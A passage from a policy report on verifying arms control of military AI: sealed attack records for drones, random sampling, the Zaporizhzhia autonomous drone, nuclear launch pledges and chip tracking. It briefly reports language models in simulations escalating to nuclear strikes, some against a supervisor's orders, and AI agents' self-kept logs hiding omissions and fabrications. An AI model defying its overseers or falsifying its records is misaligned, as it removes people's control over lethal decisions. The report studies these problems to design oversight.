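Miotto doubts that rivals will let anyone inspect their AI software, or even publish "system cards" describing its limitations, because this would expose gaps in their defences. Measures that deal with plans, equipment and accidents are more realistic. Under the Vienna Document, states already exchange information about their budgets, doctrine and planned purchases. They could voluntarily include research on military AI and the weapons that use it, then discuss what they report at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine.

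Such measures would probably help most with accidents. If the navigation software on one of B's drones failed and the drone crossed into A's airspace, A might take this for an attack. The Vienna Document gives each state a point of contact for dangerous military incidents, and Miotto proposes using it for AI failures. States could also keep a shared record of what happened and which weapon was involved.

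A phone call would let B explain quickly, but A would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI can fail in ways that its owner cannot convincingly explain or promise to prevent. A shared record might help, because A could see whether B had reported similar failures before.

Tension between governments is the main obstacle. Miotto thinks the Vienna Document is unlikely to be updated soon because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and therefore recommends voluntary steps, including by states outside Europe. OSCE members have already taken such steps in cybersecurity, where states also guard their software. Between 2013 and 2016, they adopted sixteen voluntary measures, including exchanges on doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities.

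### Are autonomous weapons unverifiable?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise the US government, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). It argued that foreign inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which states would be unlikely to allow because of the risk to their security. But it urged the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

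NSCAI had other reasons to oppose a ban, including doubts that Russia and China would keep their word. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext. But Altmann largely agrees with the commission on the technical point, writing that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

One reply is that a large weapons programme is harder to hide than a few lines of code. American policy requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before forces receive it. Engineers must retest the weapon after changes to how it operates, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise the policy for not defining which updates are substantial enough to require retesting. A programme run this way produces contracts, approvals and test flights, any of which might leak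 or show up in satellite images.

Factories could also provide physical evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites could be ready in two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and privacy concerns to be major barriers. It proposes these inspections for especially powerful new weapons, not for the software in ordinary drones.

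Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list 26 military systems whose uncrewed or AI capabilities are publicly documented. The list shows that much of this work is visible now, when no treaty forbids it and companies have reason to advertise. NSCAI mentions a Chinese manufacturer that markets its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Such advertisements would probably stop under a ban. Russia and China publish no equivalent of the American approval rules, so outsiders would have fewer documents to look for.

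Testing is harder to give up than advertising, because AI often fails in conditions that its designers did not try. An army that hid an autonomous mode and never tested it in the field could not rely on it in a war. But much of the necessary testing would be legal. A drone that highlights tanks on an operator's screen needs the same ability to recognise them as one that attacks by itself, and B could perfect that ability openly. The last step, firing without waiting for approval, might need few tests that outside observers could distinguish from legal ones.

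Evidence from programmes could therefore expose a state that is building an openly autonomous fleet, but would be much less likely to expose one that adds the last step towards autonomy to a permitted drone. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Altmann and Kallenborn, 2025) proposes checking after an attack how the weapon was used, instead of trying to establish beforehand what it can do.

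## Can a state prove afterwards that a human ordered an attack?

Inspectors cannot rule out in advance that a drone will attack on its own, so in 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. Under their scheme, a state records how its operator ordered each attack and seals the record so that it cannot change the record later. If another state raises a suspicion, a treaty body can ask for the record. The accused state can also use its records to refute a false accusation.

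Altmann published a revised version in 2024. Both versions are outlines, and their authors leave much of the detail to later research.

### How the scheme works

Suppose B has adopted the scheme for its 200 armed drones. For every attack, B records the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. The record also identifies the operator and the commander responsible, who may be the same person. In the 2013 version, each of them carries a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon will not work without the keys. The drone keeps its own record, which includes the moment it fired.

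B keeps both records, which would reveal a lot about its sensors and tactics to an enemy. The treaty body gets only their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A sealed device at the console stores the hash of the operator's record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because anyone could examine its hardware and software. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the shot and stores the time it was fired and a hash of the drone's data. Right after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the drone's box, which keeps them as evidence that the console and drone were in contact.

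Inspectors visit periodically to copy the codes and check that B has installed the boxes properly and that they work. Altmann adds the option of downloading the codes remotely over a secure channel. According to both papers, a thief who stole the treaty body's database would learn nothing useful. However, the times alone would show how often each console was used.

The two versions differ on when the body may ask for a full record. The 2013 version required evidence of a suspicious attack. In 2014, Gubrud also mentioned a possible quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 version allows requests on either basis. The request would come months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year, by which time the record should no longer help an enemy on the battlefield. But some wars last longer than that, and B might still be using the same tactics.

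### One attack, step by step

Suppose A and B are at war, and B's drone number 117 is circling over a road while its operator watches from a distant control station.

- At 14:03:20 the operator selects a truck on the screen.
- At 14:03:41 the operator orders the drone to fire. The console's glass box stores this time and the hash of the operator's record, say 7F3A (real hashes are much longer).
- At 14:03:43 the drone launches a missile. Its own glass box stores that time and the hash of the drone's data, say C21E.
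- At 14:03:44 the console's time and hash reach the drone's box.

Inspectors copy the hashes a month later. The following spring the treaty body picks this attack at random and asks B for both records. It recomputes the hashes, gets the same 7F3A and C21E, and watches the video of a hand pressing the switch. If B had changed a single frame after sealing the record, the first hash would not match the inspectors' copy.

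| What the treaty body finds | What this supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Both hashes match | B has not altered the records since sealing them | Whether the records were honest to begin with |
| The order came two seconds before the shot | The order could have caused the shot | Whether the drone would have fired anyway |
| The drone's box holds the console's code | The drone and the console were in contact around the time of the attack | Whether a person or a program sent the order |
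| The record contains both identity codes | Someone used both keys | Who held them |

The time check is much better at exposing a violation than at ruling one out. An order that came after the shot cannot have caused it, so unless a clock was wrong, those times are evidence that B violated the treaty. But a drone that had already decided to fire at 14:03:43 would produce the same two recorded times as one that waited for permission. The check also requires clocks that agree to well within two seconds.

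The evidence that a person gave the order is therefore mostly in the video and the command record. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They claim only that a state can produce a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

### How many records to check

A treaty body could not study every attack in a large war, so it would have to take a sample. Let *N* be the number of recorded attacks, *d* the number that broke the rule and *n* the number of records the body picks at random. The first pick misses every breach with probability (*N* − *d*)/*N*. If it does miss, there is one fewer lawful attack among the records that remain, so the second pick misses with probability (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying all *n* of these factors gives the chance that the whole sample misses, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of finding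 at least one breach:

1 − [(*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)].

If 20 of 1,000 attacks broke the rule and the body examines 100, this comes to

1 − (980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901) ≈ 0.88.

With only five breaches, the chance falls to 41 percent. The body would need to examine about 370 records to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one breach.

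The formula assumes that B recorded every attack and that the body can recognise a breach from its record, but either assumption could be wrong. If the body could recognise only ten of the 20 breaches from the records, the 88 percent would drop to 65. If B had recorded none of the 20, the body would find nothing even if it read every record.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the same kind of calculation. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies. A state would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to remove 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount of concern for this type of fuel. Five random checks are enough for a 50 percent chance of finding a dummy, which is the agency's target for such fuel. The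 target for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is 90 percent.

The IAEA can work out the 15 from the amount of material a bomb requires. There is no such number for autonomous attacks. Five strikes without a human order might not matter much to A if they hit trucks, but a single one on an early-warning radar could start a war.

### Attacks that leave no record

Hashes protect only the records that exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a paper about software that acts on a user's behalf, includes a short proof of this limit. If the audited party leaves out a forbidden action, the entries it does hand over are unchanged, so every signature and hash still checks out. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that the software running an agent kept about itself. Linking the entries by hashes exposed none of them, while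 a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the glass box on the drone is the closest thing to an outside log. It can be built to detect a shot independently of the drone's other systems, so an attack that no console ordered would leave an entry without a matching code. This check requires that the box work and that inspectors can later reach the drone. B must also have registered the drone, because an unregistered one would have no box.

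The victim, A, also has evidence, because it knows roughly when and where drones hit its forces and could give the treaty body a list. If B's boxes contain no entry for a strike on A's fuel depot at 03:12, B would have to explain the omission. But in heavy fighting A may not know which weapon hit what, and it could invent attacks. The lists would be easier to match if the sealed records included locations, a possibility Gubrud raised in 2014.

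### Destroyed drones and lost links

A loitering munition destroys itself and its glass box when it hits the target. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack, where B's equipment would compute and store both hashes. The data would survive, but the treaty body would lose the second box that it could inspect separately, and both hashes would come from the same station. Altmann lists the rules for such weapons as a subject that still needs research.

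Jamming is a more serious problem, and neither version of the scheme deals with it. If the link fails before the operator gives the order, a drone that obeys the rule cannot fire, so B loses the use of it. If the link fails just after the order, the attack is lawful but the console's code never reaches the drone, and B may look guilty. A treaty could treat a missing code as a reason to examine the full record, not as a violation in itself. But if jamming is common, codes will often be missing after lawful attacks, and a missing code will be only weak evidence of a violation.

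B could also cut contact with a drone on purpose. It could order the drone to find and destroy any fuel tank in a certain area, then let it fly for half an hour with its radio off. A human would have given the order before the strike, as the time check requires. A treaty that required only "an order" would allow this, but Gubrud and Altmann's rule excludes it because a person must select each target.

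Something similar happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when an experimental Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the drone's operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks. Forensic analysis showed that it was flying without a link to its operators.

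### Evidence the attacker does not control

Ukraine's investigators reached their conclusion from wreckage, without Russian records. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the remains. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and object-recognition software that was still readable because it was unencrypted. The computer alone would prove little. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but that it is available through resale markets.

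In the Zaporizhzhia case, the investigators worked out what the drone was looking for. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that when jamming cuts off a drone, no one can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is too strong for this case, though the investigators might have learned far less if the drone's software had been encrypted. Kallenborn, who has studied drone forensics, warns that sophisticated military drones may also have self-destruct functions to keep rivals from examining them.

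Kallenborn also proposes looking at how drones behave in combat. A reaction too fast for a person suggests autonomy, as does a swarm of hundreds changing course together when something unexpected happens. A swarm that follows a fixed satellite-navigation route is weaker evidence, because someone may have programmed the route in advance. Altmann would use similar signs to choose which records to demand. For example, if 60 of B's drones hit separate targets within a minute, the treaty body could ask for all 60 records and check how many operators appear in them.

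Wreckage and sealed records are more useful together. If wreckage showed that a drone had an autonomous mode, B could answer the charge that no human ordered the attack by producing a sealed record of the order. Without one, the accusation would be much harder to dismiss.

### Staged records

A record can already be false when B seals it. An operator might approve, as a formality, an attack that software had already decided on. The hashes would still match, because they only reveal changes made after sealing.

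The scheme makes faking an approval laborious. Because the box stores the hash within moments of the order, B would have to film the staged approval before knowing how the attack would turn out. The video would also have to match the drone's own data, and B would need such a video for every attack the treaty body might choose to check. Staging a few records among thousands would be much easier than staging them for a whole autonomous fleet. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

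How far to trust a record depends on who controls the recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) draws a comparison with aviation, where investigators trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent party opens it, while a logbook is only as reliable as the crew that writes it. The glass boxes are like flight recorders, since anyone can examine their design and inspectors check them. But B owns the cameras and the console that supply the record, so the record itself is more like a logbook. Inspectors could demand their own cameras in the control room, but that would bring back the intrusion the scheme is meant to avoid.

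### An order without judgement

Even an authentic record of an order may not show the kind of human control that many treaty supporters want. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The record shows that the operator of drone 117 ordered the shot 21 seconds after selecting the truck, but not whether the operator spent that time thinking about who was in it.

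*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) illustrates the limits of logs with a drone that strays into restricted airspace. A log can show whether the pilot steered the drone left or it turned left without a command, but not what the pilot intended. To establish intent, investigators have to ask the pilot, who may lie, or rely on other witnesses.

Gubrud and Altmann propose standards for the decision to attack. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, without relying on a machine's assessment. Otherwise, the commander must hold fire. The operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the Pentagon's policy on autonomy for leaving "selection" vague. If the system has marked only one possible target, the policy does not make clear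 whether the operator can just say "go".

Inspectors could check some of this by watching the video the operator saw and judging whether anyone could have identified the truck as military from it. They could also compare many records from the same operator. Someone who approved 120 targets in an hour had an average of 30 seconds for each, and someone who never refused a target the software suggested may have been approving them automatically. These patterns are suggestive at best, because a quick approval may follow an hour of watching the same building, and the commander may have had intelligence that never appeared on the screen.

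A treaty could set a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of drones per operator, and the sealed records would be good evidence of whether B kept to those limits. B could still meet both with an operator who was not paying attention.

### Recording attacks in Ukraine

Nobody appears to have published a field test of the Gubrud–Altmann scheme, or a prototype or simulation of the whole system, and Altmann was still calling for simulations in 2024. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) describes a tamper-proof recorder that would store everything a strike drone's sensors detect and every action the drone takes in response. The paper presents this as a vision, and the records would go to the drone's own mission controllers, not to foreign inspectors.

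Recording attacks is already routine on a large scale, however. Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). DELTA is the military's shared digital map and reporting system, which carries over 75,000 video streams a day. Since early 2026, crews have entered their mission reports directly into it instead of on paper forms. The office of the President of Ukraine says that drones hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that each strike was recorded.

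These numbers support Altmann's claims that armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and that hashes would add little cost. In an audit of 200,000 attacks, a random sample of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of finding a breach if 2 percent of the attacks broke the rule, but only about a 1 percent chance if 20 attacks did.

DELTA's records serve a different purpose. A Ukrainian government fund verifies each result from video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026). The fund checks what the strike hit, not who chose the target. Units earn points for verified strikes and can exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*. Units therefore have a good reason to report successes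 but no comparable reason to report strikes that went wrong. DELTA also includes an AI platform that automatically detects enemy objects in video. A commander who relied on its detections alone would not meet Gubrud and Altmann's standard.

States could test sealed records before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests giving the hashes to a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a recording is authentic. Joint hardware tests could follow the example of Britain and Norway, which together practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. An exercise with unarmed drones could measure how often jamming breaks the chain of codes and how many staged approvals inspectors recognise, without exposing information from a real war.

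## Can a promise of human control over nuclear launch be checked?

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launch, but none of these promises includes a way to check it. A sealed record of who ordered a strike is useful only after the strike, which is too late for nuclear weapons. Other states would want to know beforehand that no machine can start a nuclear war.

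### What the United States and China said

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed" that it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's account, reprinted beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has an almost identical sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Neither sentence mentions AI, although both appear in paragraphs about it. Only the American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

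These are separate press statements, not a text that both presidents signed. They contain no procedure for complaints, and affirming the need for human control is weaker than promising to maintain it. The Lima statement is therefore a political commitment, and a state that ignored it would not be breaking a treaty. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, still called it an important step and the first such statement by the two countries, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

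### Other pledges and the vote at the United Nations

France and Britain have made a broader pledge. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, notes their long-standing policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Unlike the Lima wording, this covers the work of an officer who reports a radar signal, because the report informs a decision. The resolution cites no similar pledge by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

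In the resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the network that connects sensors, leaders and weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

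Three of the four governments whose pledges appear in the resolution voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China reasoned similarly. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

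### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. When CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the United States had not issued a matching statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

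Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from Bessent. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the other, only in major military operations. The broader version would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, yet that same week the United States was opposing binding rules on such drones at the CCW conference. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

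The only joint text from Shenzhen on nuclear risks does not mention AI. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

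### From warning to launch

Five steps lead from the first sign of an attack to a nuclear launch. The Lima statement clearly covers only one of them:

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack | Mistake something harmless for missiles, or miss real ones | No |
| Analysis | Staff work out what the signals mean | Combine many reports into a single estimate | No |
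| Advice | Officers present the leader with options | Rank the options or leave some out | No |
| Authorisation | The leader decides and issues an order | Make the decision | Yes |
| Launch | Crews and machines carry out the order | Fire the missiles automatically | Only if no person made the decision |

A faulty warning can therefore lead to a launch that a human formally decides on. Suppose state B uses an AI model that detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. These numbers are invented. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

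(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. During a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time. B's leader has to supply this political judgement. A leader who knows only that the model catches 99 percent of attacks might retaliate against an attack that is almost certainly not happening, and B would still have kept to the Lima statement.

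Real error rates would be hard to establish. Mennesson and Harjani note that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in use. They also warn that the model's recommendations can seem more objective than a person's, which makes operators under pressure more likely to rely on them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise note that AI systems giving military advice of any kind can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out.

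AI's speed could help or harm. If software analyses a warning in one minute instead of five, the leader gains four minutes to think or to telephone the other side. But commanders may come to expect a faster answer, which would cancel that gain.

American plans already connect nuclear command to systems that use AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, meant to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI is central to how the strategy would analyse incoming information, and integrating nuclear command is one of its five priorities. This could bring AI into the analysis and advice that come before a launch decision, though it does not give AI any authority to launch.

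Fujimoto and Benz also review experiments in which language models played national leaders or military decision-makers. In one, all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The experiments are a reason to test advisory systems carefully, but they are poor evidence of how a military system would behave, because all the models are now out of date and none was built for nuclear command.

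The Lima wording also does not specify when a human must make the decision. In peacetime, B's leader could sign a standing order to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. Years later, machines could carry out that order without further human approval. B could argue that a human had made the decision, and the statement does not clearly rule out that interpretation.

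### What an inspection would reveal

To confirm that a country keeps a person in charge of nuclear launch, inspectors from another country would have to show that no route from a sensor to a missile bypasses that person. Random checks would be of little use because they work best against large violations, and a single hidden connection in the command network could be enough to break the pledge. Inspectors would need to see nearly all of the network, including its backups.

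If A's inspectors could examine B's nuclear command system, they would learn how to attack it. If B's warning software ignored groups of fewer than five missiles, for instance, A could open an attack with four. A could also learn which antennas to destroy or jam from details of the communication links, and whom else to kill from the rules on who takes over if B's leader dies. Mennesson and Harjani warn that poisoned training data could make a model ignore specific threats, and an inspector who knew how B trained its model would have a better idea of how to poison the data.

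The conflict between transparency and security is extreme here. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how a president would order its launch. A nuclear state that exposed its command system might lose its ability to retaliate, and with it the main protection its weapons provide. As with drones, B could also change the software after the inspectors left.

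### What states could show instead

Published doctrine would let other states compare a government's later behaviour with its stated policy. It could also give officers grounds to object if someone proposed automating a launch. But a government can keep secret procedures that contradict its public ones, or change its policy. The Biden administration set out its own explicit prohibition in a memo of October 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, but a later president can withdraw such a memo. A law is harder to reverse, at least where a legislature or court can hold the government to it. Outsiders would learn more from the laws of an open government than from those of a closed one. Pakistan raised a related objection to the UN resolution, arguing that it overlooked differences in what nuclear states disclose.

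States could also discuss their procedures. B might explain that two kinds of sensor have to agree before an alarm reaches its leader, without revealing how sensitive either one is. A could ask what happens when they disagree. A vague answer might show A where the danger is, though it would not prove a violation. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests beginning with threat assessments. One country would describe how it interprets the other's military AI, and the other could correct any mistakes. Neither side would have to open its command system to do this.

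The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could help with false alarms. If one of B's test rockets went off course, a quick call might stop A from treating it as an attack. B could also report a false alarm that a model had raised and an officer had caught. That would be some evidence that B's officers question their models' warnings, though B would choose which incidents to report and would probably leave out any that exposed a weakness.

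Under UNIDIR's idea of demonstrative verification, a state shows that it complies instead of having inspectors search for violations. For example, state B could feed a simulated attack into its warning system while observers from state A watched a control room. The officers on duty would withhold approval, and the observers would see that no launch order went out. B could cover any screen it wanted to keep secret. A would learn that a launch order on this one route needs human approval, but would learn nothing about routes B left out or settings it might change in a war.

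A demonstration would be more convincing if the human step were physical. If B stored its warheads apart from its missiles, no program could launch a nuclear weapon until people had put the two together, and A's satellites might detect them moving the warheads. But B would be slower to retaliate, and it could not separate the warheads from missiles on submarines at sea. A state that fears a surprise attack would probably refuse this arrangement, even if it had no intention of letting a machine decide to launch.

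### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

Supporters of the Lima statement can point to Chatham House's view that it helped by reducing concern that major nuclear powers might automate the decision to launch. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states opposed the UN resolution partly because even non-binding texts can create expectations about how states should behave. If so, those states take such texts seriously. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision on nuclear use (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

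Sceptics can reply that the pledge is easy to make because few leaders want to hand this decision to a machine. It may change little, while drawing attention away from warning of attacks and advising leaders, where armed forces have more reason to use AI. A pledge that nobody can check may also create false confidence. A state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can respond has the strongest motive to automate launch, and it would also have the strongest motive to hide that it had done so.

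The pledge fails Nitze's standard on timing, since A's first sign of a violation might be the launch itself. However, breaking the pledge would not give B more missiles. An automatic system might make B's retaliation more certain, but it would also make B more likely to start a war by mistake and suffer retaliation. B therefore has more reason of its own to keep this promise than it would have to keep a promise to limit its warheads. A can accept the pledge without verification as long as A does not weaken its own defences or safeguards because of it.

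The Lima statement's narrow scope is a more serious weakness than the lack of inspectors. The United States and China could extend it to cover the information and advice their leaders receive, as France and Britain have done. They would then have to agree on how far an officer can rely on a model's warning and still be in control. Mennesson and Harjani list this among the questions the UN resolution leaves open.

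## Can tracking chips and data centres reveal military AI?

Inspectors could count AI chips without going near a weapon or a command post. Counting chips can reveal the large clusters that train the most capable general models, including military clusters, but not the small models that let a drone pick its own target, because one chip can probably train such a model in about a day.

### Why treaty designers like chips

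Software is easy to copy and hide, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and powered. Very few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper concludes that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips.

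Large numbers of chips also need a lot of power. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip, and 10,000 of these draw about 10 megawatts day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the site must remove with large outdoor cooling equipment.

However, the main companies in this short supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, so two rivals could not track chips from the factory unless those governments helped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also lists the Chinese company SMIC among the few makers of cutting-edge chips, so China would have to open its own factories to monitoring.

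In an analysis published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of inspectors into three tasks: controlling the chips they know about, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips in hidden sites. They think the first two are technically feasible. If inspectors cannot establish what a known site is running, the treaty body could, as a last resort, have the site's power cut off. If new chips start to disappear, the few factories that make them could stop production. Neither remedy works on a site that nobody has found, yet the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on controlling known chips.

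### From the factory to a declared site

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which a treaty body would follow every AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. States would normally refuse to transfer chips outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

No treaty has such a register yet. A workable one might borrow New START's serial numbers and notifications. Suppose states A and B both join, along with the countries that have the factories:

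- The factory enters each chip's serial number in the register once the chip passes its tests, and accounts for the defective ones.
- The seller reports the transfer to a buyer in B, and the buyer confirms that the chip has arrived. If no confirmation comes within 30 days, the treaty body asks both of them why.
- The data centre reports where it installed the chip, and files another report if the chip moves, breaks or goes for scrap.

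Inspectors can then compare the reports with their own counts. If a site in B began the year with 12,000 chips, received 3,000, sent 500 elsewhere and scrapped 200, it should have 14,300. If inspectors count 14,100, 200 chips are unaccounted for. B could also report working chips as broken and take them away, so inspectors would want to watch the scrapped chips being destroyed, as they did with missiles.

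Counting the chips would not reveal that B had replaced some with dummies, so inspectors would also check serial numbers at random. If B had replaced 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. With only ten replaced, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Ten chips are too few to train a leading general model but more than enough for a drone.

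A printed serial number is also easy to copy. Having each chip identify itself by attestation would be safer, although many older chips may lack the security features this requires.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that if states let inspectors in, they could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips aren't moved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a technique from the IAEA, which compares the design of a nuclear plant with the finished building. The same check on a data centre could rule out a hidden room of undeclared chips.

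### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also help prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. More servers can narrow the area.

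B could delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but could not make it appear closer than it is. The main weakness is the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, for instance by installing the key in a computer near the server. The paper says chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

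Remote checks work poorly for military chips because a classified cluster with no connection to outside networks could not respond to the server. B would have to connect the cluster, admit inspectors or ask for an exemption. A register that exempted military clusters would be of little use for checking military AI.

The United States may soon require location checks on the chips it exports. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, as part of its annual defence legislation. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill allows inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The US semiconductor trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill,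 says Nvidia representatives told him, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), an earlier summary of the same reporting, describes a similar tool that Nvidia already sells. Customers use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, to monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers who install the tool want accurate readings, whereas a smuggler or a state breaking a treaty would try to falsify them.

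Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose among about four kinds of check, any one of which would be enough. One is "periodic" audits at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

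Even a stricter version of the bill would cover only part of the checks a treaty would require, because the bill applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. In a treaty with China, the United States would have to accept comparable checks on its own data centres, including military ones.

### Finding undeclared data centres

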